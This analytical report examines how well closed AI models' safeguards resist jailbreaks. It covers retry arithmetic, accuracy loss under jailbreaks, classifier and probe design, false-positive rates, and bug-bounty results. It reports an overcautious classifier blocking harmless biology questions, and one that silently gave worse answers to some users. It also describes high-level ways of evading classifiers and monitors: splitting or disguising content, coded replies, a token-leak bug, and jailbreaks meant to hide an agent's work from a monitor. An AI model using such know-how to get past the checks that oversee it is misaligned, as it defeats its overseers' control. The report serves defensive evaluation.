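Suppose a harmful project needs 20 correct answers, and each request to a closed model succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed at the first attempt is p²⁰, which is 12% if p is 0.9 and 0.3% if p is 0.75. Under these assumptions, even a weak safeguard that blocked one request in four would stop almost all attackers.

The figures overstate the protection, because an attacker can retry after a refusal. A step that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so n steps take n/p. With 20 steps and p at 0.75, the attacker needs about 27 requests instead of 20. Retrying can also defeat a much stronger safeguard. In Anthropic's tests, its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. At that rate, the 20 steps would take about 455 requests, which a script could send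 in an afternoon unless the provider banned the account first.

Some steps in an attack can't be retried. For example, an intruder who sets off an alarm may have to start again somewhere else. If an attack needs 20 requests to succeed in a row, each with probability p, and every failure sends the attacker back to the first step, the average number of requests is (1/p²⁰ − 1)/(1 − p), which grows very quickly as p falls.

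| Chance that one request succeeds | Chance that all 20 succeed first time | Average requests if the attacker can repeat a failed step | Average requests if a failure means starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 22 | 72 |
| 0.75 | 0.3% | 27 | 1,257 |
| 0.044 | Practically zero | 455 | More than 10²⁷ |

For questions typed into a chat window, the third column is usually the right one, because a refusal does little to the attacker beyond leaving a record in the provider's logs.

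The second column matters again when the attacker cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. They notice a refusal and try again, but they accept a plausible error and move on. If each answer has a 0.75 chance of being correct and the rest are plausible errors, a novice who accepts the first answer to each of 20 questions has a 0.3% chance of getting all 20 right. Asking every question five times and taking the most common answer would raise that to roughly 11% if the model's errors were independent, but would help much less if the model kept making the same mistake.

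This matters more in some fields than in others. An attacker can run attack code and see whether it works. Someone following laboratory instructions may discover only after weeks that one of them was wrong, and may not know which. Long chains of steps therefore probably protect better against a novice in biology than against a hacker. Similarly, a jailbreak scores lower on Anthropic's severity scale if its outputs mix good and bad and the user needs expertise to tell them apart.

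The n/p formula assumes that repeating a request gives it a fresh chance of success, but Anthropic's 4.4% is an average and may include some requests that nearly always fail. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse. A jailbreak could pass that test by working every time on 16 of the 20 steps and never on the other four. Retrying those four would not help, and the attacker would need a different method for each.

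### When a universal jailbreak is worth the search

An attacker can in principle finish a project with one-off jailbreaks, so whether to look for a universal one depends largely on which takes less effort. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. If a one-off jailbreak for the second model took 10 minutes to find, a universal one would save time only after about 42 requests (420 minutes divided by 10). The 10 minutes is an assumption, because the institute's figure was for a universal jailbreak of a weaker system.

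If a project has 20 steps and the attacker asks one question per step, one-off jailbreaks would take 200 minutes in total, so a universal jailbreak would not be worth finding. With three questions per step, the attacker would make 60 requests, and a universal jailbreak would be worth finding. Real projects are likely to be closer to the second case, because things go wrong and people ask for help. Sharing the method also makes it worthwhile sooner, since three people with 20 requests each make 60 in total.

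The break-even point depends on both times. If one-off jailbreaks fail a quarter of the time, each answer takes about 13 minutes and it falls to 32 requests. A longer search raises it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a red-teamer needed 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's later test systems. At 10 minutes per one-off, that search would save time only after 600 requests. A classifier that makes universal jailbreaks take that long to find would probably slow one-offs too, which would lower the number.

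The owner of an altered open-weight copy faces neither problem. Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3 still refuses a few requests, so getting 20 answers from it would take between 20 and 23 requests if the refusals fell at random. An attacker who already has a universal jailbreak for a closed model needs almost as few. One-off jailbreaks take more requests because the attacker needs a new one for each answer, and the additional failed attempts may lead to a ban.

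### The jailbreak tax

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still receive a worse answer than the model could have given. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss the jailbreak tax and defines it as the share of a model's normal accuracy lost after a jailbreak, counting only requests the jailbroken model answered. If a model normally scores 80% but scores 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

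The tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, is hard to measure on real weapons questions because only experts can judge the answers and few researchers have an unguarded version of the model to compare. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers, then tried eight jailbreaks. The worst removed up to 92% of a model's accuracy in mathematics. On school-level word problems, one jailbreak reduced the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from about 94% to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how often a jailbreak succeeded did not reliably predict how much accuracy the model lost. Fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can do, largely preserved the model's abilities. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only closed model in the study, the tax reached 26%.

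Cunningham and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks reduced the performance of a stronger closed model, Claude Opus 4. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so the second attack left the model only slightly better than chance. Anthropic's public summary accurately says the score fell from 74% to "as low as 32%", but that figure comes from the more damaging of only two attacks. The researchers did not treat the loss as reliable protection. They thought the difference between the two attacks showed that attackers could probably find methods that reduce performance less.

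*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how much capability models lose when jailbroken, supports this. The team tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people attacking Anthropic's real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of phrasing the request and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at maximum length.

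Most of that 7.7% comes from one test, on planning DNA cloning, where Opus 4.6 fell from 97% to 73.2%. Its average loss on the other four was about 3.5%, and on one of them it lost nothing. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 also outscored an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, far less than Claude Opus 4 did under either of Cunningham's attacks.

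Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so an average over all of them includes many that would be no use to an attacker. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 25 harmful biology requests. Several jailbreaks that often got through reduced the model's ability by about a third. The exception was an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced ability by less than 5%, and by only 2% on Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning. For single questions, the sceptics' premise that a jailbroken model is as useful as an unguarded one is therefore nearly true of the strongest models under the best attack, but less true for an attacker who has to use a different jailbreak.

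Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, but their result does not favor the company, and they advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. They tested only Claude models and assumed that performance losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

Their finding seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who did not see a smaller loss of ability in larger models. But the two largest models Nikolić's team tested had almost the same ability to begin with (93.9% and 95.1% on the word problems), so comparing them could not show much about the effect of capability. Some of the team's jailbreaks also rewrote the question, and even a better model cannot recover information lost in the rewriting. Zhu's set contains more attacks that give the model extra work before it can answer, which stronger models handle better.

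Even a small loss of accuracy from jailbreaking can matter to someone who cannot check the answers. Suppose each of the 20 steps were as hard as a GPQA question. An unguarded Opus 4.6, at 92.4% per step, would get all 20 right 21% of the time. A jailbroken one would do so 7% of the time at the average jailbroken score of 87.3%, and about 14% of the time with a 2% loss. Most of the difficulty in this example comes from the model's own errors, which an open-weight copy would also make. Only the gap between 21% and the jailbroken figure counts in favour of keeping the model closed.

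### Single questions and long tasks

All of these measurements come from single questions. Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools while the user does little. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 20% success rate would mean that the model got each one right about 95% of the time. A jailbreak that lowered the success rate at each step by 2% would cut the overall rate to about 10%.

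A long task also gives the provider's safeguards many chances to intervene. If a classifier had a 1% chance of stopping the agent at each action, only about 13% of 200-action tasks would finish. This assumes the checks are independent, and they may not be. A jailbreak that exploits a blind spot in a classifier will probably exploit it at action 200 as well as action 1. Partly for this reason, OpenAI also uses automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across whole conversations.

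More chances to intervene do not help if the safeguard misses them. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, without any jailbreak, complied with 12% of harmful requests in a chat window and 74% when operating a web browser. GPT-4o is an old model, and developers have since trained models for this kind of work, but the result suggests that refusal training for conversations does not automatically carry over to tasks.

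Zhu and colleagues ran a small trial of jailbroken agents on open-ended biology research. They gave 30 tasks under each of nine jailbreaks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The average performance loss was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. Losses for individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. Jailbreaks meant to hide the agent's work from a monitor succeeded in only 28% to 77% of its turns, so a real provider might have stopped many of the runs. The researchers call the result preliminary because they adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a skilled attacker might adapt them better.

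Other testers have had more success with long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also worked in multi-step agent scenarios, The Decoder reported. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 describes jailbreaks that lasted through long cybersecurity tasks and appeared to preserve the model's performance. Those attacks were designed for long tasks and covered a different subject from Zhu's, which could explain why they remained so much more effective. A jailbreak that gets answers to every question in a domain may therefore still fail when the model is run as an agent, and an attacker who wants the agent may have to search for a second jailbreak.

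## How do classifiers guard a closed model, and what do they cost?

To jailbreak a well-defended closed model, an attacker mostly has to get past its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a sample of the requests that red-teamers had sent to a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With no safeguards, the model gave substantial harmful detail about 16% of the time. That rate is low because the red-teamers had often reworded their questions into milder ones, so even an unguarded model's replies contained little of the forbidden information. Refusal training lowered the rate only to about 14%. An input classifier brought it down to 2%, and adding an output classifier brought it down to 0.5%.

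### From written rules to a working check

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary English. Some describe what to block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals or producing more of them. Others describe what to allow, such as listing common medicines or explaining school chemistry. The rules on what to allow matter because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

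A classifier learns from examples, so Anthropic turned the rules into a large set of them:

1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests that cover every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to those requests, and a second model discards any accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and rewords the examples, and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier meets the same content in many forms.
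4. Another model invents new attacks, and the team adds a stock of harmless requests from contractors.

If a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for examples from real criminals.

The input classifier is a language model that the team fine-tuned on these examples. It assesses the whole request and also blocks requests that try to set up a code, since a coded reply might get past the output classifier.

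The output classifier's task is harder because chat services show a reply while the model is still writing it. After every token, the classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate crosses a threshold. Suppose the crime publisher's chatbot begins a sentence with "The person who poisoned the colonel was". Nothing forbidden has appeared yet, but if the classifier waited for the full sentence, the reader would already have seen the name.

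### The automated test of 2025

The first prototype was too cautious to use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, the team wrote many more rules about harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model.

Sharma and colleagues then generated 10,000 attack prompts asking for information about chemical weapons. These included many of the most effective jailbreaks known at the time and some designed to get past classifiers. The attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86% of the time with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. No single way of disguising the request worked for all ten target questions.

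The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. This was not statistically significant, so the true increase could be close to zero. The rise was more noticeable among chemistry questions.

The team also tried the simpler approach of giving a general-purpose model written instructions to look for harmful content. Three versions of this cost more to run, refused more harmless requests and stopped fewer attacks than the specially trained classifiers.

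The 4.4% probably makes the classifiers look better than they are. The attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would change a prompt that failed. The team also chose its thresholds to maximise detection on its own collection of jailbreaks. However, memorising known attacks does not explain the result, because the classifiers stopped more than 95% of attempts that used techniques the team had kept out of training.

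The test is still unusually useful for comparing open and closed release, because both versions used the same model and differed only in the checks around it. Someone who downloaded the model would face only its refusal training, which stopped 14% of these attacks, and could remove that too.

### The redesign of 2026

The original system checked the request and the reply separately. Attackers found ways to divide or disguise harmful content so that neither looked dangerous alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the reply together with the request that produced it. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in it less than half as often per attempt, but it needed 50% more computing than the two separate checks.

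To reduce the cost, Anthropic's team divided the checking into two stages. The first stage passes a suspicious exchange to a stronger classifier instead of refusing it. It can be very sensitive because a false alarm only leads to a second check. Airports similarly send everyone through a metal detector and search only the people who set it off.

In the first version of this design, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and it passed about 10% of traffic on to the second stage. If checking an exchange at the second stage takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes about 0.33 units per exchange and the second adds 0.1 on average. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the total, so any further large saving had to come from the first stage.

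The team saved compute by reusing the thousands of intermediate numbers a model already computes for each token it writes. A probe is a small detector that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that, in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

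One odd word can raise a probe's score too much, so the team trained the probe on averages over 16 consecutive tokens. The final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, monitors all traffic with a probe and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. It then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers, because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes.

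| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| One check that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, beginning with a small classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, beginning with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. That fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%. The final system also did best of the four under human red-teaming.

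The drop in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic gets an 87% drop by comparing the new 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 points from 2025. But the earlier figure came from 5,000 conversations and a classifier for chemical weapons only, while the new one covers a month of traffic and a wider range of weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for a direct comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any justified refusals.

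The fall in cost may matter more for protection. A provider that has to spend nearly a quarter more on computing has a strong reason to guard only its riskiest model or to skip classifiers entirely. At 1% more, that reason largely disappears, but the provider still has to write rules and train a classifier for each kind of harm. Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would not stop a request about fraud, though another safeguard might.

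### Layers at OpenAI and Google

Google has taken a similar approach. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Pairing them with a language model prompted to look for misuse gave the best accuracy while using little compute, and Google now uses probes in public versions of Gemini. Handling very long conversations required both new probe designs and varied training examples. Such conversations are common when models work as agents, so a probe trained only on short chats could miss misuse there.

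OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage checks whether an exchange concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak. Checking the topic is simpler, but it presumably sends a lot of ordinary biology homework to the second stage. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that if the filters flag a reply as unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, human reviewers step in when needed, and the company may suspend the account.

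OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety framework. The jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers to measure only the model's trained resistance. One test uses a fixed set of prompts, half of them written by an attacking model that played no part in Astra's training. Another uses adaptive attackers that change their approach over several turns, and Astra passes only if it resists every attempt. This is a strict standard, since a model that complied with 1% of attempts would withstand 100 of them only 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors on both tests. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

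Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists similar protections: training, safeguards that act during use, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and special access for trusted users. It evaluates how much harmful use the safeguards cover separately from how well they resist jailbreaks. This makes sense because a classifier that is very hard to trick on the subjects it was trained to recognise can still be useless on others.

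The published results do not show which company's safeguards are strongest. Anthropic's main figures are for a model with classifiers, while the jailbreak scores in OpenAI's card are for a model without them. The three companies do use much the same structure, running checks that need little compute on all traffic and more compute-intensive checks on a small fraction of it.

### The safety margin

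A classifier scores an exchange, and the provider sets the threshold score at which the system blocks it. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic creates a safety margin by setting the threshold low enough to block some requests it believes are probably harmless. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. They are also meant to block high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. They allow many requests that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as scanning systems open to the public, but still block a large fraction. They aren't meant to block clearly harmless work, such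 as debugging or analysing logs, but sometimes do. Most complaints from defenders concern the last two groups.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker who gets slightly past the threshold reaches only the low-risk requests inside the margin, and has to get much further to get help with ransomware. Anthropic said at the end of June 2026 that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was of this minor kind. Anthropic made that judgment itself, and it also decides where the margin ends.

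When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback reduces the burden on honest users, who get a less capable answer instead of none. An attacker may also get an answer, but the weaker model's abilities and safeguards still limit it, so the fallback gives them little they did not already have.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Fable 5 at first silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models. After an angry reaction, Anthropic agreed to tell those users and switch them to Opus 4.8. According to the newsletter, the filters were still almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. It gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of their strictness.

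Biology had the widest margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic had found that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and judged that it could give someone developing a weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology.

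In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test or help a doctor with a clinical question. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little.

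The 85% cut suggests that most of what the original classifier blocked was harmless. It is less clear whether the narrower classifier misses more misuse. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't give detection rates for before and after the change.

Providers can also relax the checks for people they have vetted. Anthropic gave selected partners a second version of the model behind Fable 5, called Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google has a similar programme for cyber defenders. Vetting helps when a criminal and a security engineer would word a request the same way, because it relies on who is asking. It doesn't help legitimate users who have not applied or cannot prove what they do.

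### Why false positives can outnumber misuse

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still block far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of which are attempts at serious misuse. Its classifier catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 0.05% of everything else. It would block 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about one block in 54 would be correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it would block about 38,000 harmless exchanges, and about one block in 400 would be correct.

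The share of blocks that are justified is *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*), where *r* is the share of exchanges that are misuse, *d* is the share of misuse the classifier detects and *f* is its false-positive rate. The table applies this formula to 10 million exchanges, with *d* at 95% and *f* at 0.05%.

| How common misuse is | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
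|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | about 5,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |

The misuse rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. This classifier blocks more harmless exchanges than harmful ones whenever fewer than about one exchange in 1,900 is misuse.

This doesn't mean the classifier is bad. In the example, an ordinary user would be wrongly blocked about once in 2,000 exchanges, and the fallback to a weaker model would soften the effect. But false positives are not spread evenly. If all 5,000 fell on the 1% of exchanges that concern biology and chemistry, they would affect 5% of those exchanges. A chemist who used the model all day would run into them often, while most customers would never notice the classifier. An average over all traffic, such as Anthropic's 0.05%, doesn't show this difference.

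The same arithmetic helps explain why a two-stage check works. If the first stage sends 5.5% of the 10 million exchanges to the second, the second has 550,000 to assess. If all 100 harmful exchanges are among them, the harmful share rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 5,500, so the expensive classifier runs only on a group where misuse is much more common.

It also explains why a provider might be stricter with users it has already flagged, as OpenAI is with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose one in 100 exchanges from flagged accounts is misuse. A strict check with a false-positive rate of 5% would wrongly block about five harmless exchanges for each harmful one it caught. The same check on all 10 million daily exchanges would wrongly block about half a million. For similar reasons, a single block is weak evidence against the person who triggered it. In the first example, a provider that closed an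 account after every block would lose more than 50 honest customers for each misuser it removed.

### The same checks on open weights

Anyone running open weights can leave out these checks, including the probe, which reads the model's internal activity but isn't needed for the model to answer. A company that hosts the model for others could still choose to run them. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes classifiers that OpenAI made by fine-tuning its open-weight gpt-oss models. These classifiers judge text against a written policy that the operator supplies, so even a small host doesn't need to train its own. Hosts also have the weights, so they could train a probe and save most of the computing.

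Much of a closed model's protection can sit outside its weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one underlying model, and the company's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5, the public version, has additional safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is available only to partners Anthropic has chosen. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5, a downloader who left out the classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5.

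## What have jailbreak bounties found?

Anyone who wants Fable 5's full abilities and isn't one of Anthropic's chosen partners has to get past the classifiers. Developers test how hard that is with jailbreak bounties, which pay outsiders who defeat a model's safeguards and report how they did it. The practice comes from computer security, where companies have long paid for reports of flaws in their software.

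### How a bounty works

Anthropic's first private bounty programme on its Constitutional Classifiers had a typical design. Anthropic ran it through HackerOne, which manages such programmes for many firms. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of the 800 applicants, choosing them for experience, available time and ethical judgement. Some were professors or paid red-teamers and others were newcomers. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a description of the system's architecture. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got all ten answered.

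Deciding what counts as an answer is difficult, because a model can write at length without giving away anything useful. The team had a model without refusal training answer each question and turned its answers into a checklist of key information. Another model then scored each submission against the checklist. An answer passed if it scored at least half the first model's average. For most of the programme, entrants could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

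### The rounds on Anthropic's classifiers

In two months, 183 active participants submitted 113 reports, and no report got all ten questions answered. Nine reports got more than six answered when an answer needed only half the detail the unguarded model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report got more than five. Four reports got an answer to the hardest question, and more than 30 got an answer to the easiest.

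One reported jailbreak looked universal at first, but it worked because a software error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The team blamed the deployment rather than the classifier, though the difference wouldn't matter to an attacker.

Anthropic estimated its figure of more than 3,000 hours from usage logs and calibrated the estimate against participants' own reports. Its central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The entrants attacked the overcautious prototype, so the result applies to a system that no provider would sell.

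In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed the last question in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. Sharma and colleagues judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The commonly cited figure of 3,700 hours counts only time spent by the 339 people who passed at least one question, while all 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours.

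Later rounds offered larger rewards. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the maximum later rose to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues reported the results for the four classifier designs that led to Anthropic's current system. They called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model would give.

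| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 4 at half detail |
| One check that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 at half detail |
| Two stages, beginning with a small classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Two stages, beginning with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None at half detail |

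The separate checks were a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against it, after an average of 27 hours each. The first private programme had found none, but the rebuilt version was much less strict than the prototype, which probably explains part of the difference.

The third design shows more clearly that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. The bounty found none for it, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did. Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

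Testers attacked the final design, which begins with a probe, for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. Finding it took 30 hours. Anthropic calls the rate, 0.005 finds per thousand attempts, the lowest of any technique it has evaluated, but a rate based on one find is very uncertain. If the final design were as weak as the separate checks, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final design is probably stronger than the separate checks, especially since its testers had sample questions and scoring checklists to help them, but the bounty alone does not establish this.

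### Claude Fable 5

The bounties on Fable 5 concerned hacking. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported that the public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use. A private bounty received 2,000 submissions and found nothing.

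According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, the public contest tested classifiers similar to Fable 5's on Claude Opus 4.8, while the private submissions targeted Fable 5 itself. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter far more than the model behind them, in which case using a different model would matter fairly little. But the first stage of Fable 5's check reads the model's internal signals, which differ between the two models.

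Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that the outside bounty operator 0DIN tried its stock of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and found that 11 worked on the first day. Hall treats 11 as a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. These counts do not contradict the results of the bounties, which were looking for universal methods.

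After restoring access, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### OpenAI's unreported results

OpenAI has concentrated on biology and chemistry. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user, offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the agent to answer ten questions from a clean chat. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept these prizes but also required that the prompt not set off the company's moderation.

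By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same $25,000 for answering five questions instead of ten. A prompt that worked on each question with probability 0.9, independently, would pass the ten-question test 35% of the time and the five-question test 59% of the time, so the newer test is easier to pass by luck.

In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a continuing private programme that covers GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a winner might not be free to say so either, and the lack of a reported winner doesn't show that nobody won. The larger reward doesn't show this either, since OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had succeeded or because it wanted stronger attackers.

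Some of the largest contests test indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes one such recurring competition, which the security company Gray Swan runs with government institutes and several major developers. The user is the victim in these attacks, so the contests reveal little about users who want harmful help.

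### How to read a null result

If red-teamers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour, and each hour is independent of the others, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). This falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so with no finds in *T* hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T*, a result known as the rule of three. With no finds in 3,000 hours, the bound is about one per 1,000 hours. The true rate could be far lower, but if it were much higher, the red-teamers would probably have found a universal jailbreak.

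One find raises the bound to about 4.7/*T*. The table applies these formulas to four bounties.

| Bounty | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First private programme | 3,000 | 0 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 780 hours |
| Final classifier design, 2026 | 1,736 | 0 | 1 per 580 hours |
| Public contest before Fable 5's release | 1,000 | 0 | 1 per 330 hours |

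The evidence of robustness is weakest for the newest systems because people have spent less time attacking them. These systems may well be harder to break, but a short search cannot show that.

The public challenge provides a rough check on the first bound. At one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, the challenge's 3,700 hours would have produced 3.7 jailbreaks on average. It produced one, or two counting the borderline case, so the bound held. However, the two rounds used different questions, and Anthropic judged the borderline case itself.

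The larger problem is that hours of red-teaming are not alike or independent. A red-teamer learns from failures, so the fiftieth hour is more productive than the first. The 3,000 hours average about 16 for each of the 183 participants, but the one universal method against the check that reads request and reply together took 100 hours to find. A programme of 16-hour efforts could run for a very long time without finding a method like that. Some participants no doubt worked far longer than the average, but the total doesn't show how many.

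The timing of passes in the public challenge also suggests learning. All four came in the last two of the seven days, which would happen only about once in 150 times if a pass were equally likely on each day. The prize announcement may have drawn more effort later in the week, which would explain some of the clustering.

Participants can also unknowingly duplicate each other's work. When a hundred people try the same well-known trick, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. Any upper bound on the success rate from the rule of three is therefore too low for a patient specialist, even if it is roughly right for another group of similar volunteers.

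### Prizes, entrants and scoring

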